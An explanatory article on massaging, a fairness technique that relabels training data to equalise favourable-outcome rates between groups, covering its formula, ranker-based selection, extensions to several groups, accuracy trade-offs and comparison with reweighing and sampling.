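# Relabelling training data to remove discrimination: massaging and its causal interpretation

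## Discrimination in labelled data and the idea of changing the labels

Massaging is a machine learning technique for training a model on records that contain discrimination without teaching the model to discriminate. Before training, it changes some of the recorded outcomes, from unfavourable to favourable in one group and from favourable to unfavourable in another, until both groups have the same rate of favourable outcomes. Kamiran and Calders, two computer scientists at Eindhoven University of Technology, introduced the technique in *Classifying without discriminating* (2009).

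### How a model learns from past decisions

*Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, a 2013 book chapter by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, illustrates ordinary classification with a bank looking for rich new customers. The bank starts with a table of its present clients, one row per client. Most columns hold attributes, such as sex, highest degree and type of job. One column holds the label, which is the outcome to predict, in this case a high income (+) or a low one (−). This table is the training set. A learning algorithm finds regularities in it that connect the attributes with the label, and produces a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to someone whose label is not yet known. To test the classifier, the bank holds back some labelled rows as a test set and hides their labels. The classifier's accuracy is the share of its predictions that match the hidden labels.

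This procedure does not separate regularities that come from merit from those that come from prejudice, and a classifier gains accuracy by reproducing either. In an early case, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, recount that the programmer studied how the admissions staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not mention race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to *A blot on the profession*, as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost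 an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. A learning algorithm automates the tuning that the programmer did by hand, towards the same target.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, produced the effect under controlled conditions. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, each scored by admissions staff, then raised every man's score and lowered every woman's by random amounts. They varied the average change from 0 to 2.5 points. At 2.5, men gained five points on women on average, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. The researchers then trained models on the altered scores, left gender out of the inputs, and simulated admitting the top-ranked 20%. The proportion of women in the admitted class fell steeply as the men's advantage grew, and was effectively zero at 2.5.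 The class also got weaker as measured by the original scores, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women.

### Measuring the gap

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the fullest early account of massaging. Its running example is a table of ten job applicants, each labelled as successful or unsuccessful.

| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Label |
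|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | + |
| M | Native | University | Board | + |
| M | Native | High school | Board | + |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | + |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | − |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| F | Native | High school | Education | − |
| F | Native | None | Healthcare | + |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
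| F | Native | High school | Board | + |

Sex is the sensitive attribute here, the attribute on which decisions should not depend. Call it S, call the other attributes X, and call the recorded label Y. Women are the deprived group, the one with the lower rate of favourable labels, and men are the favoured group. The risk difference is the gap between the two rates:

risk difference = P(Y = + | S = favoured) − P(Y = + | S = deprived)

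Four of the five men and two of the five women succeeded, so the risk difference is 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points. Replacing Y with a classifier's predictions, written Ŷ, gives the risk difference of those predictions. Massaging changes the training labels to bring their risk difference to zero, in the hope of lowering the risk difference of the predictions.

Kamiran and Calders could have measured discrimination as a ratio (women in the table were half as likely as men to succeed) or by how much information sex carries about the label. They grant that similar arguments support these alternatives. Their choice, the gap between the two hiring rates, comes from the standard statistical test for such a difference, which divides the gap by an estimate of its random variation. The test indicates whether a gap is likely to be real, since a gap of 40 points among ten applicants could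 easily be chance. The gap itself measures how severe the discrimination is.

The risk difference does not account for X, and the ten applicants show how much this can matter. All four applicants for board jobs succeeded, including the one woman. In healthcare, one of the two men succeeded, and so did the only woman. The other three women applied for jobs in education, where no man applied and nobody succeeded. Women therefore did at least as well as men in both types of job that had applicants of both sexes. Kamiran and colleagues restrict their chapter to cases where no other attribute can justify the difference, and under that assumption all 40 points count as discrimination.

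### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Deleting the column for sex and training on the rest, the obvious remedy, fails badly in the table of applicants. The rule "reject applicants for education jobs and accept everyone else" does not use sex, and it agrees with nine of the ten recorded labels, so a learning algorithm might well learn it. Yet it accepts all five men and only two of the women, a risk difference of 60 points, which is larger than the difference in the original records.

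Kamiran and Calders use the term "redlining effect" for discrimination that persists after the sensitive attribute is removed, because other attributes carry the same information. The name comes from the former practice of drawing a red line on a map around areas where banks would not invest, which excluded the residents by race without mentioning race. Kamiran and colleagues find the same effect in a German dataset of loan applicants, where credit rating correlates with age. Deleting age does not help much, because home ownership and other attributes predict it well.

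Kamiran and Calders measured the effect by training decision trees on unaltered data with and without S. A decision tree classifies people through a series of questions about their attributes. The table gives the risk difference of the predictions in percentage points.

| Dataset | Label | Sensitive attribute | With S | Without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Credit rating | Age | 11.09 | 9.32 |
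| US census income | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and Crimes (US) | Level of violent crime in a community | Share of Black residents, above or below a threshold | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch 2001 census | High-level occupation | Sex | 34.91 | 17.92 |

On the US census data, which cover 48,842 people, deletion did not reduce the risk difference (the rise from 16.48 to 16.65 is too small to be meaningful). One likely reason is that the remaining columns include a person's relationship within the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife". On the Dutch data, deletion cut the risk difference by almost half, but nearly 18 points remained. How much deletion helps depends on what the other columns in a dataset reveal.

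One can also delete the attributes that correlate most with S, as well as S itself. Kamiran and Calders used this as a baseline and found that accuracy falls along with the risk difference. On the census income data, almost all their combinations of a cleaned training set and a learning algorithm did at least as well as the baselines on both accuracy and risk difference. Deletion also may not satisfy the law. They point to the Australian Sex Discrimination Act 1984, which also covers less favourable treatment on the ground of a characteristic that generally goes with a person's sex.

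Free text makes deletion even harder, as the admissions experiment shows. Isley and colleagues turned the applicants' essays, letters, résumés and transcripts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that summarise a text. A model could predict gender from these embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen man as more probably male than a randomly chosen woman; guessing gives 50%.) After they neutralised names, pronouns and other signs of gender in the documents, the AUC was still 81.3%.

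### Changing the labels instead

Even without the sensitive attribute, a learning algorithm may reproduce the discrimination in its training labels by using the remaining columns. Massaging tries to remove that discrimination by changing the labels. It relabels some members of the deprived group from − to + and equally many members of the favoured group from + to −, starting with those for whom a preliminary model's predictions are least certain.

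Changing the labels is a form of pre-processing, meaning that it takes place before training. Kamiran and colleagues describe two alternatives. One is to alter the learning algorithm during training so that it avoids discriminatory rules, which they did for decision trees. The other is to correct the classifier after training, for instance by changing the score a person needs for a favourable prediction. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) still uses this division. It lists label changes under pre-processing, together with reweighing, which gives training examples different weights but leaves their labels unchanged. Changing the data is practical because any learning algorithm can then be used, whereas a method built into decision trees does not help someone whose data suit another kind of classifier. However, removing discrimination from the data may not remove it from the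 predictions. Kamiran and Calders consider it likely that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data will discriminate less, but they support this with experiments rather than a proof.

Kamiran and Calders presented the idea at a conference in Karachi in February 2009. The abstract of *Classifying without discriminating* describes "massaging the dataset by making the least intrusive modifications" that leave it unbiased, and reports that on credit approval data the method reduced discrimination significantly without losing too much accuracy. Earlier research had mostly looked for discrimination in existing records. Kamiran and Calders saw their work as the logical next step, for people who already know their records are discriminatory but still need a classifier. The 2009 version used naive Bayes both to select the labels to change and to train the final classifier, while the 2011 paper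 allows any combination of models for these two steps. Massaging has since become a standard baseline, and *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) compares its method with massaging and with simply deleting the sensitive attribute.

### Three situations that call for it

Kamiran and Calders describe three scenarios in which someone might want such a classifier, and the labels are wrong for a different reason in each.

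In the simplest case, the past decisions were biased. For example, an employment bureau has kept records of job candidates and wants to automate part of its matching. A match counts as successful if the company hired the candidate, but companies have systematically favoured white men for senior board positions. The bureau wants to learn what companies look for in a candidate apart from race and gender, and the labels only partly reflect this.

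The same problem can arise without discrimination in the everyday sense. Suppose several researchers survey patients in different hospitals with vague questions, such as whether the patient is anxious, and the researcher covering the Eindhoven area records a yes more readily than the others. A model trained on the pooled answers will predict unusually high rates of anxiety in Eindhoven. Here S is the region, and requiring equal rates across regions assumes that the researchers differ more than the patients do, which could be false.

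The hardest case is when group membership stands in for a fact that is missing from the data. For example, a borrower who loses a job may be able to rely on family for support, which matters greatly to a bank but is difficult to observe. If family support correlates with ethnicity, a bank that uses ethnicity will predict defaults more accurately. The labels may be correct, but Kamiran and Calders still consider the practice ethically and legally unacceptable. They cite a study of mortgage lending, according to which denying credit on such grounds is illegal even though it may be economically rational.

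From the outside, this last case can be hard to tell from biased decisions. Isley and colleagues discuss a hiring algorithm at Amazon that was widely reported to have marked down résumés containing the word "women's". This is usually attributed to prejudice in the historical hiring data, but they argue that a model lacking some job-relevant fact correlated with gender could have behaved in much the same way. In an example from their own data, a model trained on the original, uncorrupted admissions scores gave an application about 0.64 points more (plus or minus 0.56) when they rewrote it to look like a woman's. The difference nearly disappeared in models with a broader set of features, which suggests that gender had been a proxy for information missing from the embeddings.

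### What the method takes for granted

Kamiran and Calders state three assumptions, and call them strong.

Kamiran and Calders look for the most accurate classifier whose risk difference is zero, and they measure accuracy against the recorded labels in the test data. This is odd in the employment bureau example, because accepting a woman whom a company wrongly rejected counts as an error. They admit that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process, but argue that any other measure would require assumptions about which labels are wrong and would favour methods that share those assumptions. The problem does not arise when the labels are correct and group membership stands in for missing information.

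Massaging uses the sensitive attribute S to prepare the training data, but Kamiran and Calders also want the finished classifier to judge new applicants without it. This rules out the simple correction of setting a lower passing score for the deprived group. They worry that such a correction amounts to reverse discrimination, for which a user may have to answer in court, and they find it contradictory to use the sensitive attribute to make decisions independent of it.

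Finally, the overall share of favourable predictions should stay close to the share of favourable labels in the data, because a bank can make only so many loans and a university has only so many places. Without this restriction, one could equalise the acceptance rates of men and women among the ten applicants by accepting two more women or rejecting two more men. Keeping the total at six favourable labels means that three of the five men and three of the five women must have one, so one woman must gain a favourable label and one man must lose his.

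## How massaging counts, picks and flips labels

Massaging flips labels in pairs, one in each group. It uses a formula to find how many pairs a dataset needs, and a preliminary model to choose the people. Kamiran and Calders give the procedure as follows:

1. Train a ranker on the recorded data. A ranker is a model that gives each person a score, which estimates the chance of a favourable label.
2. List the members of the deprived group who have an unfavourable label, highest score first. These are the candidates for promotion.
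3. List the members of the favoured group who have a favourable label, lowest score first. These are the candidates for demotion.
4. Calculate K, the number of pairs to flip.
5. Change the first K labels on the promotion list to + and the first K on the demotion list to −.
6. Train the final classifier on the altered data.

The ranker has no role after step 5.

### How many pairs

Let n_d and n_f be the sizes of the deprived and favoured groups, n the total, and p_d and p_f the numbers of favourable labels in the two groups. Each pair takes one favourable label from the favoured group and gives one to the deprived group. After K pairs, the risk difference is

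(p_f − K)/n_f − (p_d + K)/n_d = original risk difference − K × n/(n_d × n_f)

Setting this to zero gives

K = risk difference × n_d × n_f / n

After the flips, the number of favourable labels is (p_f − K) + (p_d + K), which equals p_f + p_d for any K. The overall acceptance rate therefore does not change, as Kamiran and Calders require. They also show that no smaller set of changes closes the gap while keeping the total fixed. Demoting a woman or promoting a man would widen the gap, so more flips would be needed to close it.

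For the ten applicants, K = 0.40 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. Kamiran and Calders score them with naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each attribute as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the evidence together. The two lists look like this:

| List | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion (women with −) | Native | High school | Education | 40% |
| | Non-native | University | Education | 2% |
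| | Non-native | University | Education | 2% |
| Demotion (men with +) | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | 69% |
| | Native | University | Board | 89% |
| | Native | High school | Board | 98% |
| | Native | High school | Board | 98% |

The woman at 40% becomes a success and the man at 69% a failure, which closes the gap.

The census income data need far more changes. They cover 16,192 women and 32,650 men, with a risk difference of 19.45 points, so K is about 2,106 and massaging changes 4,212 labels, or 8.6% of the total. Some of these changes are needed only to keep the number of high-income labels fixed. Without that condition, promoting about 3,150 women and demoting nobody would also close the gap. The changes affect the women's labels most, because only about 1,750 women (11%) had a high income to begin with. After massaging, more than half of the women's high-income labels are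 ones the method added.

K is seldom a whole number, and Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a gap in favour of the deprived group. That gap is tiny in the census data, where one pair moves the risk difference by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but it can be large in a small dataset. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, an online teaching text, gives an example in which five of six citizens and one of four non-citizens have a favourable label. K is 1.4, which rounds up to 2. After two pairs are flipped, three of six citizens and three of four non-citizens have a favourable label, so the gap goes from 58 points in favour of citizens to 25 points against them. Rounding down to one pair would have left a smaller gap of 17 points in favour of citizens. It would also have left unchanged the label of the second non-citizen on the promotion list, whose score was only 9%.

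### Why borderline cases go first

Relabelling any K women and any K men, even at random, would bring the risk difference of the training labels to zero, but the choice affects what the final classifier learns. If a woman's record resembles those of people who almost never succeed, labelling her a success contradicts a pattern that may have nothing to do with sex, and a classifier trained on many such labels will predict badly. Relabelling a woman whose record fits either outcome does less harm.

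There is also reason to think that discrimination affected the borderline people. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), model a biased decision in three steps. The decision-maker first works out a fair score from the candidate's qualifications, without regard to sex. He then adds a fixed bonus b for a man or subtracts b for a woman. Finally, he accepts the candidate if the adjusted score is above a threshold. A candidate whose fair score is more than b from the threshold gets the same decision with or without the bias. The authors consider this consistent with social science experiments on how people discriminate.

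One of their simulations shows how well massaging can correct such a decision-maker's bias. In it, 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply to a university. Their test scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100, the threshold is 70 and b is 5, so a man needs more than 65 and a woman more than 75. The bias harms women who scored 71 to 75 and helps men who scored 66 to 70, about 500 people in each group. The university accepts 35% of the men and 25% of the women, a risk difference of 10 points, and the formula gives K = 0.10 × 10,000 × 10,000 / 20,000 = 500. If the ranker ordered each sex by test score, massaging would flip exactly the labels that the bias had changed.

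This perfect repair depends on men and women being equally qualified, on the ranker recovering the order of the fair scores, and on the groups being equally large. With 20,000 men instead of 10,000, the bias would harm 500 women and help 1,000 men, but K would be 667. Whether those flips are wrong depends on how the university selects. Žliobaitė and colleagues distinguish between accepting everyone above a set threshold and ranking candidates to fill a set number of places. If the threshold is fixed at 70, massaging promotes 167 women too many and leaves 333 men with a place they did not earn. If the university instead has 9,500 places, an unbiased ranking would fill them with everyone above roughly 68, and massaging gives each sex the right number of places.

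"Borderline first" describes the order only approximately. Kamiran and colleagues place the decision boundary at a score of 50%, but the promotion list starts with the highest score, however far above 50% it is. In their chapter's version of the applicant table, the first woman to gain a favourable label has a score of 66%, so the ranker would have accepted her. Massaging thus flips labels that conflict with the ranker's scores first, then close calls, and then, if K is large enough, labels that match the scores. The single pair in the 2011 example is already of this last kind, since the woman's score of 40% and the man's score of 69% matched their original labels of rejected and accepted.

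*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) trains an ensemble, a collection of models whose predictions are combined, and considers flipping only the recorded labels that differ from the ensemble's predictions. It starts with the strongest disagreements, flips a label only if doing so narrows the gap between groups, and stops when the disagreements run out, even if a gap remains. Massaging always reaches a zero risk difference in the training labels, but to do so it makes some flips that no model's predictions support.

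### A ranker trained on suspect labels

The ranker learns from the same labels that massaging is supposed to correct, so its scores reflect their bias. Among the ten applicants, a native man with a high school education who applied for a board job scores 98%, while a woman with an identical record scores 93%. The gap is wider in the 2013 chapter, where two native graduates apply for jobs in education. The man scores 92% and the woman 66%.

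Kamiran and colleagues accept that the ranker may be discriminatory. They argue that such a model is unacceptable as the final result but can still be used to find the members of each group closest to the boundary. This is a good answer to one part of the problem, a penalty that applies equally to all women. Naive Bayes multiplies every woman's odds of success by the same factor for being a woman, which lowers the women's scores without changing their order. Since women and men are on separate lists, this has no effect on who gets promoted.

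The answer is weaker when the bias works through other attributes. Only women applied for the education jobs, and all three were rejected, so the ranker treats an education job as strong evidence against a candidate. If those rejections were discriminatory, women who applied for such jobs have the best claim to a new label. Yet in a larger dataset they would be at the bottom of the promotion list, below women who applied for the same jobs as men. The ranker would then reproduce the redlining effect that massaging is meant to correct. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues leave the sensitive attribute out when they train their ensemble, and let users leave out correlated attributes too. They acknowledge that dropping the sensitive attribute will not work where the other columns reveal it.

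The choice of ranker also decides whose label changes. Kamiran and Calders report results for naive Bayes and for a nearest-neighbour ranker, which scores people by the labels of the seven most similar records. They tried many others and obtained similar results, but rankers with similar overall accuracy can relabel different people. In the table of applicants, four of the five people with only a high school education succeeded, compared with one of the four graduates. A ranker based on education alone would therefore demote the graduate who applied for a board job instead of the healthcare applicant whom naive Bayes selects.

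Ties also leave some choices to chance. Two of the three rejected women have identical records and scores. If K were 2, massaging would relabel only one of them as a success, and the published algorithm has no rule for choosing which. Ties are common when the ranker is a decision tree, because everyone with the same answers to the tree's questions gets the same score.

*Themis-ml* (2017), an early library of fairness methods, lets the user supply any ranker, while scikit-fair's *Preprocessing* documentation describes a version with a built-in logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted attributes to estimate a probability. *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification* (2019) adapts massaging to data that arrive continuously. It divides the stream into chunks, checks each one for discrimination, and trains a new ranker on any chunk that needs correcting. Whether an applicant's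 label is flipped could therefore depend on who else is in the same chunk.

### Choosing flips by their effect

Another approach estimates how much each flip would change the final classifier. In *Label Flipping for Group Fairness*, Thandri and Pradhan (2025) compared several orders for flipping training labels, using logistic regression and data on credit, income, reoffending and police stops. One order began with the labels the model was least certain about. Another used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training label were different, without retraining it. The researchers flipped labels one by one in each order and tracked the risk difference of the predictions.

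Flipping the least certain labels first did not reliably reduce the risk difference. Flipping labels at random did reduce it, but reaching zero required flipping close to half of them. Flipping labels in order of estimated influence reduced it to zero with fewer than 5% of the labels on most of the datasets. Retraining the model to measure the effect of each flip directly was too slow for the larger datasets. On income data from Iowa, choosing the next label this way took 2,053 seconds, compared with 6 seconds using influence functions.

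The poor result for uncertainty shows that uncertainty alone does not reliably identify which labels matter. Flipping an uncertain label can have little effect on the final classifier, for instance because many similar records outweigh the change. The result is not direct evidence against massaging, because Thandri and Pradhan's uncertainty ordering ignores group and the direction of the flip. It can promote a man as readily as a woman, whereas every pair of flips in massaging narrows the gap in the training labels.

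Influence functions also have drawbacks. Thandri and Pradhan chose labels purely for their effect on fairness, without considering whether the labels were plausible. By the time the predictions reached parity, accuracy had fallen by 4.8% to 44%, depending on the ordering. The estimates apply to only one model, so the altered data may not suit another.

Thandri and Pradhan also object that massaging serves only one definition of fairness, equal rates of favourable outcomes. The formula for K comes directly from the risk difference, so someone who wanted a classifier to make equally many mistakes in each group would need a different formula.

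### Several attributes, groups and classes

Massaging as published handles one sensitive attribute with two values and a label with two values. Closing the gap on that attribute can widen the gap on another, as the ten applicants show. In the original table, five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives had a favourable label, a gap of 58 percentage points. Massaging by sex promotes a native woman and demotes a non-native man. This removes the gap by sex, but now all six natives and none of the non-natives have a favourable label, so the gap by ethnicity grows to 100 percentage points.

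Kamiran and Calders recognise this problem but leave it open. In their example, black women are deprived and white women favoured, although women as a whole are deprived. For a sensitive attribute with several values, they suggest choosing some of the values to define the deprived group and merging the rest. scikit-fair includes a tool that does this for combinations of attributes, for example by defining white men as favoured and everyone else as deprived. Merging makes the formula for K usable again, but it hides differences within the merged group. If native men were the favoured group among the ten applicants, the two non-native women would still be last on the promotion list, with scores of 2%, although they are the only combination of sex and ethnicity with a success rate of zero.

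A better extension is to count the flips separately for each group. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare each group's rate of favourable labels with the overall rate and allow a chosen tolerance. With no tolerance, the count is

flips needed = group size × (overall rate − group's rate)

where a positive number means promotions and a negative number demotions. For two groups this gives K promotions and K demotions, exactly as in massaging. For any number of groups the counts add up to zero, so the overall rate still does not change. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested only two groups, but the calculation for the ten applicants, whose overall rate is 60%, is simple:

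| Group | Favourable labels | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Native men | 3 of 3 | −1.2 |
| Non-native men | 1 of 2 | +0.2 |
| Native women | 2 of 3 | −0.2 |
| Non-native women | 0 of 2 | +1.2 |

Rounded to whole people, this means demoting one native man and promoting one non-native woman. The gap by sex closes as before, but the gap by ethnicity shrinks to 17 points instead of growing to 100. However, the flips are less plausible. The lowest-scoring native man is at 89% and both non-native women are at 2%, so according to the ranker's scores, all of these labels are very probably right. Dividing people more finely leaves fewer borderline members in each group, so the method has to go further down each list.

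Parity also becomes harder to define and reach as the number of groups grows. *Towards Fairness and Privacy* (2024) averages the gaps between every pair of groups, which takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons for k groups. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) expresses parity as only k − 1 equations that a classifier must satisfy, which is enough because if each group matches the next, they all match. *GFLC* (2025), a method for correcting labels, scores each possible flip partly by its effect on the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. This works for any number of groups, but a flip in a group between the lowest and highest usually leaves the ratio unchanged, so it adds nothing to this part of the score even if it brings that group closer to the average.

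Labels with more than two values raise a different problem. Kamiran and Calders suggest treating one class as desirable and merging the others, but note that some undesirable outcomes are worse than others. A university that admits, wait-lists or rejects applicants would have to merge the wait-listed and rejected classes, and its classifier could no longer distinguish them. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (2024) keeps the classes separate and aims to make each class equally likely in every group, but it weights the training examples instead of relabelling them. A relabelling method with the same aim would have to choose whose labels to change and which new class to give each person. A single score for the chance of success is not enough to make both choices. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues leave extending their method to several classes for future work. *Fairness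 Meets Privacy* (2025) handles several classes but leaves several sensitive attributes for future work.

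## How much accuracy is lost when labels are changed

Kamiran and Calders score every classifier against the recorded labels, including any that discrimination produced. A classifier that matched every label would have the same risk difference as the records, so one with a smaller risk difference must differ from some labels, and each mismatch counts as an error. The smallest possible number of errors depends only on the sizes of the two groups and on how much the classifier reduces the risk difference.

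### The price for a perfect classifier

Suppose a classifier predicts all n recorded labels correctly, and someone then changes its predictions to narrow the gap. The only changes that help are accepting a member of the deprived group whose recorded label is unfavourable and rejecting a member of the favoured group whose recorded label is favourable. Each adds one error, so accuracy falls by 1/n. Each such acceptance narrows the gap by 1/n_d and each such rejection narrows it by 1/n_f, where n_d and n_f are again the sizes of the deprived and favoured groups.

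If the overall acceptance rate has to stay the same, the changes must come in pairs, as they do in massaging. Each pair lowers accuracy by 2/n and, as in the calculation of K, narrows the gap by n/(n_d × n_f). Dividing the loss by the gain gives an exchange rate:

accuracy lost = 2 × (n_d/n) × (n_f/n) × reduction in risk difference

If the acceptance rate is free to move, the cheapest course is to make every change in the smaller group, where one person shifts the group's rate the most:

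accuracy lost = (size of the smaller group / n) × reduction in risk difference

Kamiran and Calders prove that no classifier can beat these rates. Both trade-offs are linear, so removing the last point of discrimination loses as much accuracy as removing the first. Accuracy keeps falling at the same rate if a user goes past zero to reverse the gap.

The ten applicants are split equally between the two groups, so both formulas give a loss of half a point of accuracy for each point of risk difference removed. Removing the 40-point gap lowers accuracy by 20 points, or two errors in ten predictions. In the census income data, 33% of the people are women and 67% are men. Each point of risk difference removed lowers accuracy by 0.44 points if the acceptance rate is fixed and by 0.33 points if it is not, so removing the whole gap of 19.45 points lowers accuracy by 8.6 or 6.4 points. The 8.6 matches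 the percentage of labels that massaging changes in these data, because a classifier that reproduced the massaged labels perfectly would disagree with the recorded labels exactly where massaging had flipped them.

The loss in overall accuracy looks small when one group is small, but overall accuracy then reveals little of what happens to that group. With a fixed acceptance rate, the same number of predictions change in each group, so a much larger share of the smaller group is affected. The table gives the accuracy lost for each point of risk difference removed.

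| Smaller group's share of the data | Overall, acceptance rate free | Overall, acceptance rate fixed | Within the smaller group, rate fixed | Within the larger group, rate fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If a group makes up a tenth of the data and the gap is 20 points, removing the gap lowers accuracy by 3.6 points overall, but by 18 points within the small group and 2 points within the large one. In the census income data, accuracy would fall by 13 points among women and 6.4 among men.

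### Why real classifiers lose less

No real classifier is perfect, and changing an imperfect prediction sometimes corrects an error. Let a be the classifier's accuracy. A randomly chosen prediction is right with probability a, in which case changing it adds an error, and wrong with probability 1 − a, in which case changing it removes one. The expected cost of a change is therefore a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 errors, and Kamiran and Calders show that the exchange rates shrink by this factor:

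expected accuracy lost = (2a − 1) × loss for a perfect classifier

The factor is 0.72 for a classifier that is right 86% of the time, and zero for one that guesses at random between two labels, because changing labels does not lower the accuracy of random guesses.

The calculation treats every prediction as equally reliable, which is seldom true. Since 89% of the women in the census data had a low income, a low-income prediction for a woman is probably right more often than the average prediction. Reversing such predictions at random would therefore reduce accuracy by more than the formula gives.

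If the model gives scores as well as labels, less accuracy is lost by changing its least reliable predictions. Suppose the scores are accurate, so that 60% of the people who score 60% have a favourable label. Rejecting one of them instead of accepting them adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 errors on average. Rejecting someone who scores 98% adds 0.96 errors, and rejecting someone who scores 50% adds none.

Massaging the table of ten applicants promotes a woman with a score of 40% and demotes a man with a score of 69%. If the scores were accurate, making the same two changes to predictions for new applicants like them would add 0.20 + 0.38 = 0.58 errors on average. For a pair from the far ends of the two lists, a woman at 2% and a man at 98%, the changes would add 1.92 errors, almost as many as the 2 they would add for a perfect classifier. The first changes therefore add few errors, and later changes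 add more as they reach people whose scores are closer to 0% or 100%.

Kamiran and Calders expected this pattern but did not give a full mathematical analysis. They tested it on the census income data with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and naive Bayes. Setting a different passing score for each sex gave considerably better combinations of accuracy and risk difference than changing predictions at random.

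Separate passing scores require the sensitive attribute S at prediction time, but Kamiran and Calders want the finished classifier to work without it. They therefore treat these results as a theoretical upper limit, since a classifier without S has less information. Massaging changes borderline labels in the training data to get close to that limit. How close it gets depends on how the final learner responds to the changed labels, which the theorems do not cover.

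### Rivals that leave the labels alone

Kamiran and Calders call massaging "rather intrusive" and propose methods that bring the risk difference of the training data to zero without changing any label. Reweighing gives each record a weight that depends only on the person's group and label:

weight = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s and Y = y)

A record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of the applicants succeeded, so successful women would make up 30% of the records if group and label were unrelated. They actually make up 20%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5.

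| Group and label | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, + | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, − | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, + | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, − | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

After weighting, 60% of each sex have a favourable label, and the overall rate is still 60%. A learner that counts records now counts each woman with a favourable label one and a half times. For a learner that minimises errors, misclassifying her counts one and a half times as much, so Kamiran and Calders describe reweighing as a form of cost-sensitive learning.

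Reweighing needs no ranker, so it avoids the arbitrary choices that come with one. But it treats clear and borderline cases alike. The successful women score 93% and 76% in the ranking for massaging, and both get a weight of 1.5. Rare combinations can also carry a lot of weight. The one rejected man accounts for a fifth of the total weight, so his other characteristics (he is a non-native graduate who applied for a healthcare job) strongly influence the classifier.

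For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders use the weights to decide how many copies of records to include. Uniform sampling draws records at random, with repetition, from each combination of group and label until the combination reaches its expected size. In their example of 40 records, the deprived group has 8 favourable and 12 unfavourable labels, and the favoured group has 12 favourable and 8 unfavourable. Sampling brings each of the four combinations to 10 records.

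Preferential sampling is designed to produce the same sizes but uses a ranker to choose the records. It removes the highest-scoring rejected women and the lowest-scoring accepted men, then duplicates the lowest-scoring accepted women and the highest-scoring rejected men. Among the ten applicants, it removes the rejected woman at 40% and the accepted man at 69%, and duplicates the accepted woman at 76% and the rejected man at 30%.

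Preferential sampling removes the same two people whom massaging relabels. The two methods always select the same people if they use the same ranker, because the number of records to remove from each list works out to K and both methods take them in the same order. Massaging keeps these people and reverses their labels, while preferential sampling drops them and repeats K existing records in each group that already have the label that group needs more of.

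All the women who applied for jobs in education failed. Massaging relabels one of them as a success, which gives the learner an example against the rule that education applicants fail. Preferential sampling removes her and leaves two failures, so the rule still fits every education applicant in the data. Keeping to recorded patterns helps accuracy on recorded labels, but preferential sampling cannot add examples of women succeeding in a type of job where none has.

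Preferential sampling also cannot always limit its copying to borderline cases. In the census income data, it has to add about 2,106 records of women with high incomes, but the data contain only about 1,750 such women. It must therefore copy every one of them at least once, and can favour borderline cases only for the remaining few hundred copies.

### The original experiments

Kamiran and Calders compared these methods on three of the datasets in which they had measured the redlining effect: the US census income data, the crime data on 1,994 American communities, and the 2001 Dutch census. They removed minors, people in some middle-level professions and people with unknown professions from the Dutch data, which reduced it from 189,725 records to 60,420.

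They used ten-fold cross-validation, which means splitting a dataset into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until each part has been the test set once. In each round, they cleaned only the nine training parts and left the test part as recorded. They then pooled the ten sets of predictions to calculate one accuracy and one risk difference for each method.

Kamiran and Calders compared five ways of cleaning the data: reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling with a naive Bayes ranker, and massaging with either a naive Bayes or a seven-neighbour ranker. They combined each with five learners at default settings (naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour classifiers with one, three and seven neighbours). The baselines were the same learners trained either on untreated data or on data without the sensitive attribute and its closest correlates.

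On the census income data, massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of high accuracy and low risk difference. Reweighing and uniform sampling did reasonably well but not as well, although reweighing kept accuracy high. One of the largest reductions came from preferential sampling with the seven-neighbour classifier, which lowered the risk difference from 17.93 to 0.11 points. The pattern was much the same whether or not the finished classifier could use sex as an input. On the other two datasets, where the risk difference started at around 40 points, Kamiran and Calders report that it fell substantially with very little loss of accuracy.

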